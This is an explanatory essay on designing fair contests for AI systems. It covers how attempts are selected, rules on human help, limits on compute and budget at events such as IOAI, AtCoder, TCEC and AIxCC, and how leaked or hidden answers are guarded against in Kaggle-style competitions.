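1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has a 0.2 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. On a paper of six such problems, it would solve 1.2 on average with one attempt at each and 5.4 with ten. At seven points a problem and no partial credit, its average score would rise from about 8 to about 37, above the gold threshold at the 2025 IMO.

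Real selectors make mistakes. Suppose a selector accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then submits one of the accepted answers at random. If it accepts none, it submits any attempt.

| Attempts | Random choice | Selector that is right 90% of the time | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.999 |

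With the imperfect selector, the chance of success levels off at 0.69 however many attempts the system makes. Because wrong answers are four times as common as right ones, they still make up 31% of the answers the selector accepts. Extra attempts therefore help only as far as the system can recognise a correct answer.

It therefore matters who chooses among the attempts. If the system chooses, the contest also measures its skill at checking, which would benefit users outside the contest too. If a mathematician chooses, the score includes the mathematician's skill. In the table, replacing the imperfect selector with a perfect human one raises the chance of success after ten attempts from 0.66 to 0.89. That adds about 1.4 solved problems on a six-problem paper, even though the person has written no part of any solution.

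The formula gives an upper limit, because real attempts are not independent. A system that averages 0.2 may always solve one problem in five and never solve the others, in which case ten attempts do no better than one. Ginsburg's results suggest that the gains can still be large. On the 2025 IOI problems, a procedure that repeatedly generated, evaluated and refined solutions raised the tuned model's score from 291 to 468, past the gold threshold of 438.3. This 177-point gain was slightly larger than the 161 points gained from training.

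A sensible rule allows any selection that the system performs itself, bans selection by people, and makes entrants report the number of attempts. The ban has to cover complete runs too. An engineer who runs a system ten times on the whole paper and submits the run that looks best is selecting, and so is a company that enters ten variants and announces only the winner. In programming contests that show a score for each submission, the scores identify the best attempt, so the organiser should also cap the number of submissions.

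### Separate classes at CASP

An organiser can put assisted and unassisted entrants in separate classes instead of banning human help. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest usually held every two years, does this. Research groups predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins before the experimental results are public. In one class, automatic servers receive a protein's sequence and return a prediction with no human involvement. In the other, which CASP calls human, people also run programs but may inspect the results and intervene. The sixteenth round, in 2024, had 48 registered servers and 161 human groups. According to the timetable by Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, servers had three days for the first phase and human groups had two weeks.

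The comparison between the classes therefore mixes human judgment with extra time. A project scientist at the Baker lab, a leading protein-design group, wrote on the lab's forum that its human team typically used the additional days to run more computer sampling or to concentrate the sampling on parts of the protein that people suspected were wrong (krypton, 2016). Only the second use depends on judgment. To isolate the value of judgment, the same lab would have to enter a server and a human group with equal time. Some labs do enter both, but the human groups still have longer.

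In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP's human class and won by a wide margin, using some manual steps. DeepMind then improved the system until it performed as well without intervention. A system's class is therefore a poor guide to how much people contributed to its result, so the organiser still needs a record of what they did.

By 2024 most groups were building on versions of AlphaFold, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, and improving on them through steps such as preparing better inputs and modelling only part of a protein. For single protein chains, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that groups had missed none of the overall folds, so human help had little room to make a visible difference. The top three groups all came from one lab, so even the leading entries may not represent independent approaches.

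In the first phase of CASP's 2024 round, groups predicted some protein complexes without knowing how many copies of each chain the complex contained. The organisers then supplied the number and opened a second phase. The difference between the two predictions indicates how much the information helped. Other contests could do the same; a mathematics contest, for example, could collect answers before and after providing a formal translation or a hint.

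Classes can also separate entrants by resources. *The IOL-AI Challenge*, by Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, describes an AI challenge at the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad that limited each of its 46 teams to one modest graphics processor for 30 minutes. The organisers tested 15 frontier and open models separately without this limit.

### The rules of IOAI²

The machine track at the 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) had unusually detailed rules on human help. IOAI published them in a rules document and in *AI Model Track*, a later set of questions and answers on its website, and the two differ in places. On 4 and 6 August, systems had six hours a day for three tasks, in parallel with the students' rounds. Each system ran on its owner's hardware and wrote code that trained a model, and Kaggle ran and scored the code on standard hardware.

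**The system.** The website defines an AI system as a combination of a model, a harness that lets it write and run code, and a method of coordinating its agents. This definition usefully covers software but omits hardware, which IOAI did not restrict. The rules document counts entries by model, while the website uses "models" in one place and "AI systems" in another, so it is unclear whether the same model in two harnesses would have counted as one entry or two.

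IOAI let each organisation enter at most three models, of which at most one could be unavailable to the public. A university lab counted as one organisation, as did a company with fewer than 500 employees. In larger companies, each business unit under its own vice-president or managing director counted separately, and IOAI gave the departments of Google DeepMind as an example. A company with five such units could therefore have entered 15 systems. Counting the whole company as one organisation would have limited best-of-n more effectively.

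**Starting and continuing.** IOAI supplied a short starting prompt, and the operator could enter nothing else to begin the run. If the system stopped by itself, the operator could enter a continuation prompt, also from IOAI. Because this text was fixed, the operator could use it only to tell the system to carry on. However, entrants could still write their own system prompts, the standing instructions inside the harness, so the common starting prompt only partly equalised the instructions that systems received. Beyond this, operators could only watch and restart failed services. The system had to submit its own answers, using credentials from IOAI, and could make up to 50 submissions per task. It could look up their scores and use them to choose among its attempts.

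IOAI required entrants to declare internet access, code execution, search tools, outside libraries, multiple agents, private tools and human-written prompts, but only "expected" them to publish their costs. A compulsory declaration at the time of the contest prevents the common confusion over which tools a model could use. When OpenAI announced its result at the 2025 ICPC, it was unclear whether its models had been able to run their code. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, learned from an OpenAI researcher ten days later that the models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access.

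**The system's own report.** The system had to write a short technical report on every problem within 30 minutes of the end of each day, and IOAI planned to publish these reports. They may be useful for teaching, but a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, so they are poor evidence that the operator obeyed the rules. To check compliance, IOAI wanted execution traces, which are time-stamped records of everything the system read, wrote and ran, including the work of any subordinate agents and all human-written system prompts.

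IOAI did not let an organisation withdraw once it had taken part in either session. After seeing its percentile scores, the organisation had 48 hours to choose between its own name and a pseudonym. This is a reasonable compromise, because poor results stay in the ranking, which keeps the other entrants' percentiles correct, and companies have less to fear from entering. But the public still can't tell whose system did badly if it is listed under a pseudonym. IOAI left open whether an organisation with three systems could name its best one and hide the other two. It should have made the choice apply to all of them.

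The two documents conflict on awards. Under the rules document, only open-weight and publicly accessible models could win, because the jury could reproduce their results independently. The jury would rank internal models for reference only. The website made medals conditional on a verified score under the organisation's own name, with verification through confidential execution traces, and did not mention excluding internal models, so a laboratory with an unreleased model could reasonably have thought it was eligible. The rules document offered a certificate, while the website offered official medals and an invited talk. A trace can show that nobody intervened in the original run, and a successful repetition shows that the system can do it again, so an organiser should ask for both where possible.

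Each entrant could nominate one representative to the track's jury, subject to approval by the existing jury and the board. Jurors could propose decisions, but only the board and the scientific committee could make binding ones. IOAI promised to show the traces only to the jurors it assigned to verification, but neither document prevented it from assigning a competitor's nominee. Riis objected to competitors' involvement in the Rybka panel. Entrants' representatives can help explain how a system works, but they shouldn't judge rivals or see rivals' traces.

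The students' olympiad in Astana had 473 students from 108 countries, according to TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026). IOAI had said that several major AI laboratories were interested in the machine track, and its timetable allowed about six weeks from 10 August for community submissions, checking and approval. But it does not appear to have published a ranking or a list of entrants by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the verification worked.

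### A disclosure form

Organisers can collect most of this information on one form. Entrants should complete the first part before the problems are released, so that they can't adjust their description to fit the result. They should complete the rest within a day of the competition ending and before they see any marks, which makes it harder to reinterpret a human intervention once they know it mattered.

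| Item | What the entrant states | When |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal name, parent company, contact person, and every other entry from the same company | Before |
| Models | Exact versions, whether the public can use them, and whose models or code they build on | Before |
| Training | Latest date of the training data, and any tuning on past papers or similar problems | Before |
| Human-written text | Full prompts, hints and example solutions | Before |
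| Tools | Internet, search, code execution, proof checkers, libraries and private tools | Before |
| Selection | How the system chooses among its attempts, and the planned number of attempts | Before |
| Question format | Who transcribed, translated or formalised each problem, with the resulting text | After |
| Attempts | Actual number per problem, and the number of complete runs, including abandoned ones | After |
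| Interventions | Time, person, reason and exact text or command for every human action | After |
| Changes to answers | Every difference between the system's output and the submission | After |
| Resources | Elapsed time, hardware, amount of text processed and cost | After |
| Records | Location of the execution trace and the frozen entry, and how long the entrant will keep them | After |

The organiser should publish the completed form with the score. If an entrant has good commercial reasons to keep some prompts or traces confidential, an independent checker can read them and the organiser can record this on the public form. If an entrant refuses to show a checker the list of human interventions, the organiser can still publish the score but should put it in the assisted class.

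## Setting limits on time, hardware and money

Contests for people usually limit time and little else, because each contestant has only one brain. A company that runs 1,000 copies of its model throughout a four-and-a-half-hour IMO session uses 4,500 machine-hours, or about half a year of one machine's time. Both that company and a rival running a single copy would meet the students' time limit.

A wall-clock limit restricts elapsed time but not the number of machines running, so it equalises very little. It does cap the length of a single line of reasoning, because copies of a system can't share out steps that each depend on the one before. But the copies can try 1,000 approaches at once and check one another's work. Ginsburg reports that the Nemotron system that outscored every student at the 2026 IOI had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as they did. That list doesn't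 include hardware, so the system's 37-point lead over the best student shows what it could do in the same time with an unstated amount of computing power.

### Four measures

An organiser who wants to limit more than the clock can cap hardware, spending or energy.

| Measure | What it controls | How entrants get round it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The longest single line of reasoning | They run more copies or faster chips | Newer chips do more in the same hours |
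| Fixed hardware | The total calculation during the contest | They do the work beforehand, in training or in stored tables | The chosen machine soon looks slow, or suits only older kinds of program |
| Tokens or money | How much text a system processes, or what that costs | They use a larger model per token, or set their own price | Prices fall, so the same budget buys more |
| Energy | The physical cost of the run | They leave out cooling or idle machines | Newer chips do more calculation per watt-hour |

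Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and most companies charge by the token. A cap on tokens is easy to state, but it favours large models, which do more calculation for each token. A cap on money corrects for this if prices reflect costs. An outside team pays the list price, but a company that enters its own model can set any price, and an unreleased model has no price. The amount of computing that a fixed sum buys also changes quickly. If a machine running one copy of a model rents for $3 an hour, $1,000 pays for 74 copies for four and a half hours. If the rent falls to $1.50, the same sum pays for 148 copies for the same time.

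A hardware limit is the easiest to enforce if the organiser owns the machines. Kaggle runs entries on its own computers for a limited number of hours, and prize challenges such as the ARC Prize and AIMO set similar limits. But the largest models don't fit on modest hardware, so a strict limit can exclude the systems people are curious about.

Energy is the one measure that applies to both people and machines. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 90 watt-hours in an IMO session. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that draws up to 700 watts, uses 90 watt-hours in about eight minutes at full power. An organiser can meter a machine in the room, but an entrant whose model runs in a data centre can only estimate its share of the electricity, and nobody outside can check the estimate.

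All four measures start when the contest opens, so they exclude training, and a tight cap gives entrants a reason to do more of the work beforehand.

The organiser also has to decide whether to set a budget for each problem or one for the whole paper. Students choose how to divide four and a half hours among three problems, and part of the skill is knowing when to give up on one. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), a test of this skill in language models, gives a model one allowance of actions for a whole contest, tells it how many remain and awards nothing for problems it doesn't submit. An organiser who wants to compare machines with students should use a shared budget like this. Separate budgets are better for finding out which problems a system can solve, because a system that spends too much on one problem still has its full budget for the others.

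### Eight cores at the world chess championship

Computer-chess organisers argued about hardware long before AI companies entered olympiads. From 1980, small computers had a separate world championship because they could not compete with mainframes. By about 2000, ordinary PCs were winning most of the open tournaments, and in 2002 the ICGA merged the championships into one annual event. Some programmers then moved to machines with dozens of processor cores.

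In *Times They Are A Changing*, Levy announced that no entry in the 2009 world championship could use more than eight cores. Shops sold eight-core computers, but if the championship allowed 40 or 80 cores, most programmers would have to find an expensive machine to do their best. "One should not be able to buy the title in this way," he wrote. He promised to review the limit every year. Larger machines could compete in a separate event at the Computer Olympiad, the ICGA's annual festival of games between programs, but not for the world title.

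Levy believed that most of the competing programmers agreed. On the forum that carried his announcement, one participant said they had not talked to a single games programmer who did. Another suspected that the rule was aimed at Rybka, which had 40 cores. Others doubted that the number of processors mattered so much, since the program Zappa had used 512 at the 2006 championship and had not won. Someone also complained that the rule was unfair to the poorer entrants it was supposed to help, because it excluded second-hand computers with 16 slow cores, which could cost less than new ones with eight fast cores.

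The most careful objection to the eight-core limit came from the eventual winner's side. ChessBase's *Rybka wins 17th World Computer Chess Championship* (2009) argued that loose limits encourage innovation and strict limits make a tournament cheap to enter, but that the eight-core limit did neither. In its view, the limit ruled out technically interesting clusters of ordinary parts and rewarded whoever bought the most expensive workstation.

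The rule's wording also caused trouble. Levy had to specify in *Clarification of the 8-cores rule for the WCCC* that he meant logical cores, on one motherboard with at most four sockets. According to Chess Daily News' *Report from the 17th World Computer Chess Championship*, the organisers later allowed small clusters with eight cores in total, but nobody told Lukas Cimiotti, who looked after Rybka's hardware. He had already bought an expensive Intel processor and would have preferred two cheaper machines. Organisers should finalise the hardware rules before entrants start buying equipment.

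The results support ChessBase's complaint. ICGA's *17th World Computer Chess Championship* lists the hardware beside each score. Rybka, Junior, Shredder and Hiarcs all ran on eight cores of the same top-end Intel processor and scored 8, 6.5, 6.5 and 6 points out of nine, so the differences between them came from the programs and, over nine games, from chance. The ICGA later disqualified Rybka over the borrowed code. The Baron had four cores at 2.0 GHz, against the leaders' eight at 3.2 GHz, and scored 3. Nobody can tell how much of its deficit was due to the hardware. A hardware maximum stops richer entrants from getting further ahead, but it doesn't bring the others up to the limit.

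### Open and equal hardware

The ICGA had introduced the eight-core limit as an experiment and dropped it the following year. From 2010 it ran two events: the world championship, again open to any machine, and a World Chess Software Championship, in which every program ran on the same kind of computer. This was better than the eight-core limit because each title had a clear meaning. Levy recalled that Don Beal had already run tournaments on uniform machines at Queen Mary College in London for several years, though programmers were less enthusiastic about them.

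The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online league that broadcasts its games around the clock, also uses the organisers' hardware. TCEC gives each side 30 minutes plus 10 seconds a move in its lower divisions, rising to two hours plus 15 seconds a move in the final, called the Superfinal. An engine that runs out of time loses, and the game is not replayed. The Superfinal has 100 games, enough to estimate the rating difference to within about 50 Elo points if half of them are drawn. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports the result of season 29, Stockfish's twelfth win in a row.

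Even here, organisers have to define "equal". Traditional engines run on a computer's central processor (CPU), while engines built around large neural networks, such as Leela Chess Zero, need graphics processors (GPUs). No single machine is fair to both, so TCEC has a separate computer for each kind, as Chessdom describes. Organisers still have to decide how powerful a GPU matches a given CPU. They could match them by price, by energy use or by buying the best of each, and whether a CPU engine beats a GPU engine depends partly on this choice. Any AI contest that tries to equalise a system built on one large model and a system built on many small ones will face the same problem.

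The ICGA deliberately left hardware open in Go. Levy explained that machines had already beaten the human champion in chess, so the aim there was to find the best program. They had not yet done so in Go, and the association wanted programs to reach that point as soon as possible. The Go program Fuego played at the 2009 Olympiad on eight linked machines with eight cores each. The UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament that the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo started in 2007, also let entrants use their own computers. In shogi, by contrast, the Denou-sen restricted each program to one processor once programs were beating professionals.

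| Format | Examples | What a win measures |
|---|---|---|
| Open hardware | World Computer Chess Championship in most years, Go at the Computer Olympiad, UEC Cup | The program with its machine, including how well it uses many processors |
| A maximum size | World Computer Chess Championship, 2009 | The program with the best machine its owner could buy under the limit |
| The organiser's hardware | TCEC, World Chess Software Championship | The program, on that type of machine |

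Programs may rank differently on different types of machine. One that spreads its work well over 50 cores may lose to a simpler program when both run on four. Unrestricted hardware lets entrants benefit from this skill, a real programming achievement that would not show on a small standard machine.

### AtCoder's finals

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites about a dozen of the world's best competitors to its World Tour Finals. Competitors in the heuristic division work on one optimisation problem that nobody expects to solve perfectly, and their programs earn points for the quality of their solutions. In 2025 OpenAI sponsored the event and entered a model alongside the human competitors.

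According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), contestants in the ten-hour final could resubmit without penalty but had to wait five minutes between submissions. This limits everyone to about 120 attempts, which hardly affects a person but prevents a machine from submitting thousands of variants and keeping the best. AtCoder ranked contestants provisionally during the day, then ran each contestant's last valid submission on fresh inputs, so tuning a program to the visible tests gained nothing. These rules suit a mixed field of people and machines because they limit what a machine can gain from many attempts without requiring anyone to inspect it.

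AtCoder runs all submitted programs on its own servers, so the finished programs competed on equal hardware. The contest page set out the time, the submission rules and the judging, but no limit on the computing power OpenAI's model could use to write its programs. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* notes that OpenAI did not reveal which model it had used.

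The model ran without human help and led for most of the day before Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a margin of about 9.5%. The scores are specific to that problem, so the margin doesn't measure a difference in skill. Dębiak described himself as "barely alive" by the end, so a ten-hour limit also tests stamina in people, but not in machines.

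AtCoder spread its 2026 heuristic final over two days, presumably to let the contestants rest. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) barred submissions between 22:00 and 08:00 and offered an extra 600,000 yen, the Humanity Prevails Award, to anyone who won the contest and beat OpenAI's agent. The night pause stopped submissions but not computation. A person who works through the night is tired the next day, whereas a program can search for ten more hours and the only cost is money. An organiser who wants the pause to apply to machines has to require entrants to suspend their runs and show the suspension in the execution trace.

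The organisers also chose a problem intended to suit people, but OpenAI still won by a wide margin, which is hard to express in points. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. This estimate is rough, but it is more informative than a percentage because people can compare it with their own work.

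The algorithm division followed, with seven hours to solve five problems that have exact solutions, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300, while the best human scored 4,300. The length of the contest affected the size of that gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that after two hours the system was stuck on the two hardest problems, and no person had solved more than one problem. The system solved one of the two after about three hours and the other later.

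The system had no internet access, so its conditions matched the human ones in several respects. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described it as a model with a small harness for applying more compute during the contest, but he did not say how much. The result is strong evidence that a machine can beat the best competitive programmers in the same amount of time, but outsiders can't tell whether repeating it would cost a hundred dollars or a million.

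Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, did publish the cost of a similar result. With the organisers' permission, its agent entered one of AtCoder's regular four-hour heuristic contests in December 2025 and finished first, ahead of 804 people. Sakana AI reports that the agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 20 a minute, at a total cost of about $1,300. No person could make 4,773 attempts in four hours, but readers can see how much of the win came from the volume of trial and error and decide whether it is worth $1,300 to them. The company also reported that the agent's rating over all its contests ranked it only 66th among active users, a better guide to its strength than a single win.

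### Equal budgets in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) limited computing by capping each team's spending. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges built from real open-source programs. Each team could spend $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on commercial language models, a total of about $2,500 per challenge.

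The *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (AIxCC, 2025) closed most of the loopholes in a spending cap. The organisers supplied the cloud accounts and model credentials, and charged for models at the providers' public prices so that no team could gain from a private discount. Teams could use outside computers only if the organisers approved them. If a system overspent its cloud or model budget, none of its later submissions counted. The organisers calculated model spending from usage logs sent by the teams' own systems, and could check these logs against the providers' bills because they had issued the credentials.

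Scoring rewarded speed and accuracy as well as results. A working repair earned six points if submitted immediately, and its value fell steadily to three at the deadline. The value of an input that demonstrated a flaw fell from two points to one in the same way. This gave teams a reason to run many machines at the start, but the budget limited how long they could do so.

To discourage guessing, the organisers multiplied each challenge score by

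1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of a team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. At r = 0.9 the team loses almost nothing, at 0.5 it loses 6% and at 0.4 it loses 13%. A team that is right once in ten tries keeps only about a third of its points. This does the work of AtCoder's five-minute wait, and it suits contests with no natural number of submissions. It also affected the ranking. Theori's raw score was higher than that of Trail of Bits, but Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, calculated that its accuracy penalty cost it 16.3 points and dropped it to third place.

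Trail of Bits (2025) published what every team spent:

| Team | Score | Spent on models | Total spent | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $29,400 | $103,300 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $21,100 | $39,600 | $181 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $11,500 | $31,800 | $151 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $12,200 | $75,400 | $490 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $2,900 | $57,800 | $425 |
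| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $1,100 | $39,800 | $379 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $631 | $7,200 | $751 |

No team used up either allowance, and the teams together spent 38% of the money available. Team Atlanta came closest, after sizing most of its machines to fit the cloud budget. Its system sent 696,500 queries to language models, which generated about 642 million tokens in reply, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025).

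The ranking by model spending almost matches the ranking by score, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain changing places. Higher spending may have won points, but breakdowns also contributed to the match, because a crashed system neither scores nor spends. Trail of Bits, Theori and Lacrosse all had severe breakdowns. Zhang and colleagues suspect that one large program, Wireshark, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte, filled the disks of Trail of Bits and Theori. Shellphish reported that it had set its model budget incorrectly.

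Zhang and colleagues also tested cheap, standard methods by giving Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, a working demonstration of each of the 63 planted flaws and asking it to repair them. It repaired 33 for about $120 in model fees, although two experts then needed a week to check the repairs from this kind of test. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three. So with equal budgets, teams could not blame a low score on a lack of money, but the scores mostly measured whether a complex system could run unattended for six days.

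The budget also covered only the final. Each finalist had received $2 million to improve its system over the preceding year and had three unscored practice rounds. In the first round, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), teams had $20,000 for cloud computers and $10,000 for models to spend on two challenges. Other organisers should copy the practice rounds, because an entrant that has never run under a spending limit may stop too early or misjudge how to divide the money.

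The organisers' headline cost needs careful reading because they describe it in two ways. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average of about $152 per competition task. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme's manager, Carney, describes the same figure as the cost of one success, meaning any accepted demonstration, repair, report assessment or group of linked findings. Total spending of $359,000 implies about 2,360 successes, but the teams found only 54 different planted flaws and repaired 43. Repeats probably explain much of the difference, since Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw.

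Dividing the same $359,000 by the 43 repaired flaws gives about $8,300 each. This overstates the cost of using one system, because seven teams searched the same code and the money also paid for finding 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The two calculations differ by a factor of more than 50, so an organiser should publish the total and the counts and let readers choose the denominator.

### Matching human conditions or reporting the cost

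Some organisers want machines to have the same hours, number of submissions and internet ban as human contestants. Matching the limits supports the claim that a machine beat people at their own contest, and AtCoder's finals and the 2026 IOI result are good evidence for that claim. Spectators also understand matched limits. But the match is always partial because nobody can give a machine a student's hardware, and a short time limit hurts the richest entrant least. A strict limit can also hide an important result. Google's 2024 system needed days for its IMO problems, so its result under the students' time limit would have been far below what it could do.

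Others prefer loose limits with full reporting. A result can then support the claim that a system can do a task at all, and readers can see how much it cost. This suits a field where the interesting question is whether machines can reach a certain level, as Levy argued for Go. It also gives later entrants something to improve on, such as a result that took three days and $100,000 this year. However, the approach depends on entrants reporting their costs. Sakana AI chose to publish its own, but companies with expensive wins have little reason to do the same, and a company's estimate for its own unreleased model is hard to compare with another team's bill.

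Neither policy is enough to show that one AI system is better than another. That requires equal budgets, as in the AI Cyber Challenge, or equal machines, as at TCEC. Budgets also affect who can take part. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding tracks with small budgets, since individual developers can't spend what the finalists spent, and a track for open-source models, which only one finalist used.

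An organiser can avoid choosing one policy for everyone by letting entrants run for the same hours as the humans with no cap on hardware, metering what they use, and publishing the score at several levels of spending, for example after $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Readers can then compare the entrants' best results at the highest level and their efficiency at the lowest. This is easy in programming contests, because a computer marks every submission and records its time, and the usage log shows the cost at that moment. In a proof exam, people mark the answers, and marking several versions of each would multiply their work, so the organiser should ask for one final answer to each problem and the total cost.

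For such comparisons, the disclosure form should record resources in common units: machine-hours by type of chip, tokens read and written, and cost at public prices. For models with no public price, the organiser should apply a fixed rate per machine-hour. If an entrant won't supply these figures, the organiser should leave it out of any ranking presented as a comparison of systems.

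## Sealed problems, frozen entries and outside data

Equal budgets don't make a contest fair if one entrant already has the answers. A student in an exam hall can at most remember old papers, but a machine may have read much of the public web in training, may be able to search it during the run, and may submit hundreds of times and learn from each score. Organisers mainly guard against this with sealed problems, which no entrant or developer can have seen before the contest, and frozen entries, which are programs that entrants submit before the problems are public and can't change afterwards.

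### How answers reach a machine

A model may solve an old problem by recalling its solution, so organisers should write new problems for each contest. If they must use published material, they should take only what appeared after the model's training data ends. RealMath, a test that draws its questions from recent research papers, does this, according to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026).

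Even a new problem may have a solution close to a published one. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, treat this kind of contamination as a spectrum. At one end the model reproduces a solution it has read, and towards the other it recombines known techniques in ways that can count as real research. Their test has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, so there were no solutions to leak, and a computer checks each proof. But on a budget of $300 a problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four systems solved none, so the test can't rank those four.

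Problems can also leak through the people who prepare them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred unpublished problems, and has access to some of the problems and solutions. Setters can also leak a problem by testing a draft on a commercial chatbot, because the company that runs the chatbot receives the text. For First Proof, a test that uses their own unpublished results, a group of mathematicians switched off the option to share their conversations for training, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. An organiser should therefore keep problems from anyone connected with an entrant, test drafts only where the provider stores nothing, and use each problem once.

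A machine with internet access can look for a solution during the run or receive one from a person, so organisers usually run entries offline. DrivenData, which hosts data-science contests, runs each entry in a container, a closed software environment, without network access (DrivenData's *Code submission format*). An organiser can allow searching if the answers are unpublished, and First Proof does, because mathematicians also search the literature.

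An entrant can also work out hidden answers by submitting chosen guesses and watching how the score changes. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), Whitehill used this method to reach a perfect score, and fourth place out of 848, in the first stage of a medical-imaging contest without training any model. He won nothing, because that stage was mostly for information. Showing scores to fewer decimal places slows the method but doesn't stop it, so organisers also need to cap submissions and base the final ranking on data that never produced feedback. Entrants who break a cap can be banned. The organisers of ImageNet, then the top yearly contest in computer vision, barred the Chinese company Baidu for twelve months for submitting too often, according to *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*.

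### Kaggle's code competitions

In Kaggle's older format, entrants download all the data, including the test questions without their answers, and upload a file of predictions, according to a copy of Kaggle's help text on Hugging Face. Entrants can therefore study the test questions or answer them by hand. One early fix was to release most of the test data late. According to an entrant's account in the AI Incident Database, a contest on recognising fish in photographs released about 1,000 test images at first and another 12,000 a week before the deadline. Only around 300 of the 2,300 people who had started submitted in the second stage.

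Code competitions avoid this by bringing the program to the data. They usually work as follows:

1. The entrant writes a notebook, a document containing code that Kaggle can run, and attaches any outside data and model files it needs. The entrant sees the training data and a sample that shows the format of the test.
2. The entrant switches off the notebook's internet access and submits it.
3. Kaggle runs the notebook again on its own machines with the real test questions. It has to finish within a fixed time, often nine hours, and gets no score if it crashes or runs over.
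4. Kaggle marks the answers and shows the score on one part of the test set, which forms the public leaderboard. Entrants can submit only a few times a day, commonly five and sometimes one.
5. Before the deadline, each team selects its final entries, usually two.
6. After the deadline, Kaggle publishes the private leaderboard, the ranking on the rest of the hidden test data, and awards the prizes on that.

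The limits differ between contests. According to Packt's guide to Kaggle, entrants often skip the rules page, which sets the number of daily submissions and final entries and the policy on outside data. The rules in HeroX's listing for a code competition run by the trading firm Optiver also limit each person to one account and ban private sharing of code or data between teams. Without these rules, a team could multiply its daily allowance by opening more accounts.

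In some forecasting contests, Kaggle reruns the selected notebooks after the deadline on data from the following weeks. This data cannot leak before the deadline because the events have not yet happened. Kaggle staff argue in *Position* (2025) that leakage and contamination are the most pressing problems in testing AI, and that competitions help by supplying new tasks. They have an interest in making that argument, but their format does prevent leakage and contamination better than a fixed public test does. The ARC Prize and AIMO also use hidden test sets.

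### Outside data, models and paid services

Entrants usually bring external data, meaning any training data or pretrained model that the organiser did not supply. *Kaggle Gemma 4 Good Hackathon* (2026), an entrant's notes on one contest, quotes the core of Kaggle's rule, which permits external data if it is "publicly available and equally accessible to all participants at no cost". Kaggle's standard rules now also allow data, models and tools that cost money if they are "reasonably accessible to all" and of "minimal cost". The contest host decides what is reasonable. For example, the rules treat a small subscription to a better chatbot as acceptable, but not a dataset licence that costs more than the prize.

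For pretrained models, this means that entrants can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but a company can't use a private model that other teams can't get. DrivenData explicitly lists pretrained models as external data and requires a licence that permits commercial use. Entrants can still adapt a permitted model, and how well they do this often decides who wins.

Paid services such as ChatGPT run on their owners' computers, so an offline notebook can't call them. Entrants can use them only beforehand, for example to write code or generate practice questions, and the host may then have to judge whether the cost was reasonable. Sending contest data to these services can also put the data at risk. DrivenData's *Problem description* for a contest on children's speech recordings bars participants from doing so.

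The "minimal cost" test is vague, and an organiser who applies it after the deadline will disappoint some entrants. Organisers should publish a list of approved models and services before entries open, with a cutoff date for additions.

### A winning entry with the answers inside

The best-documented case of cheating on Kaggle involved a contest to predict how quickly pets would find a home, using listings from the Malaysian adoption site PetFinder.my. A team called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize with a score of 0.912 out of 1. VICE's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had obtained the hidden test answers, probably by scraping them from Kaggle or the adoption site, and encoded them in its program. The team spread the code that read the answers across many functions with ordinary names, and used only some of the answers to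 keep the score believable.

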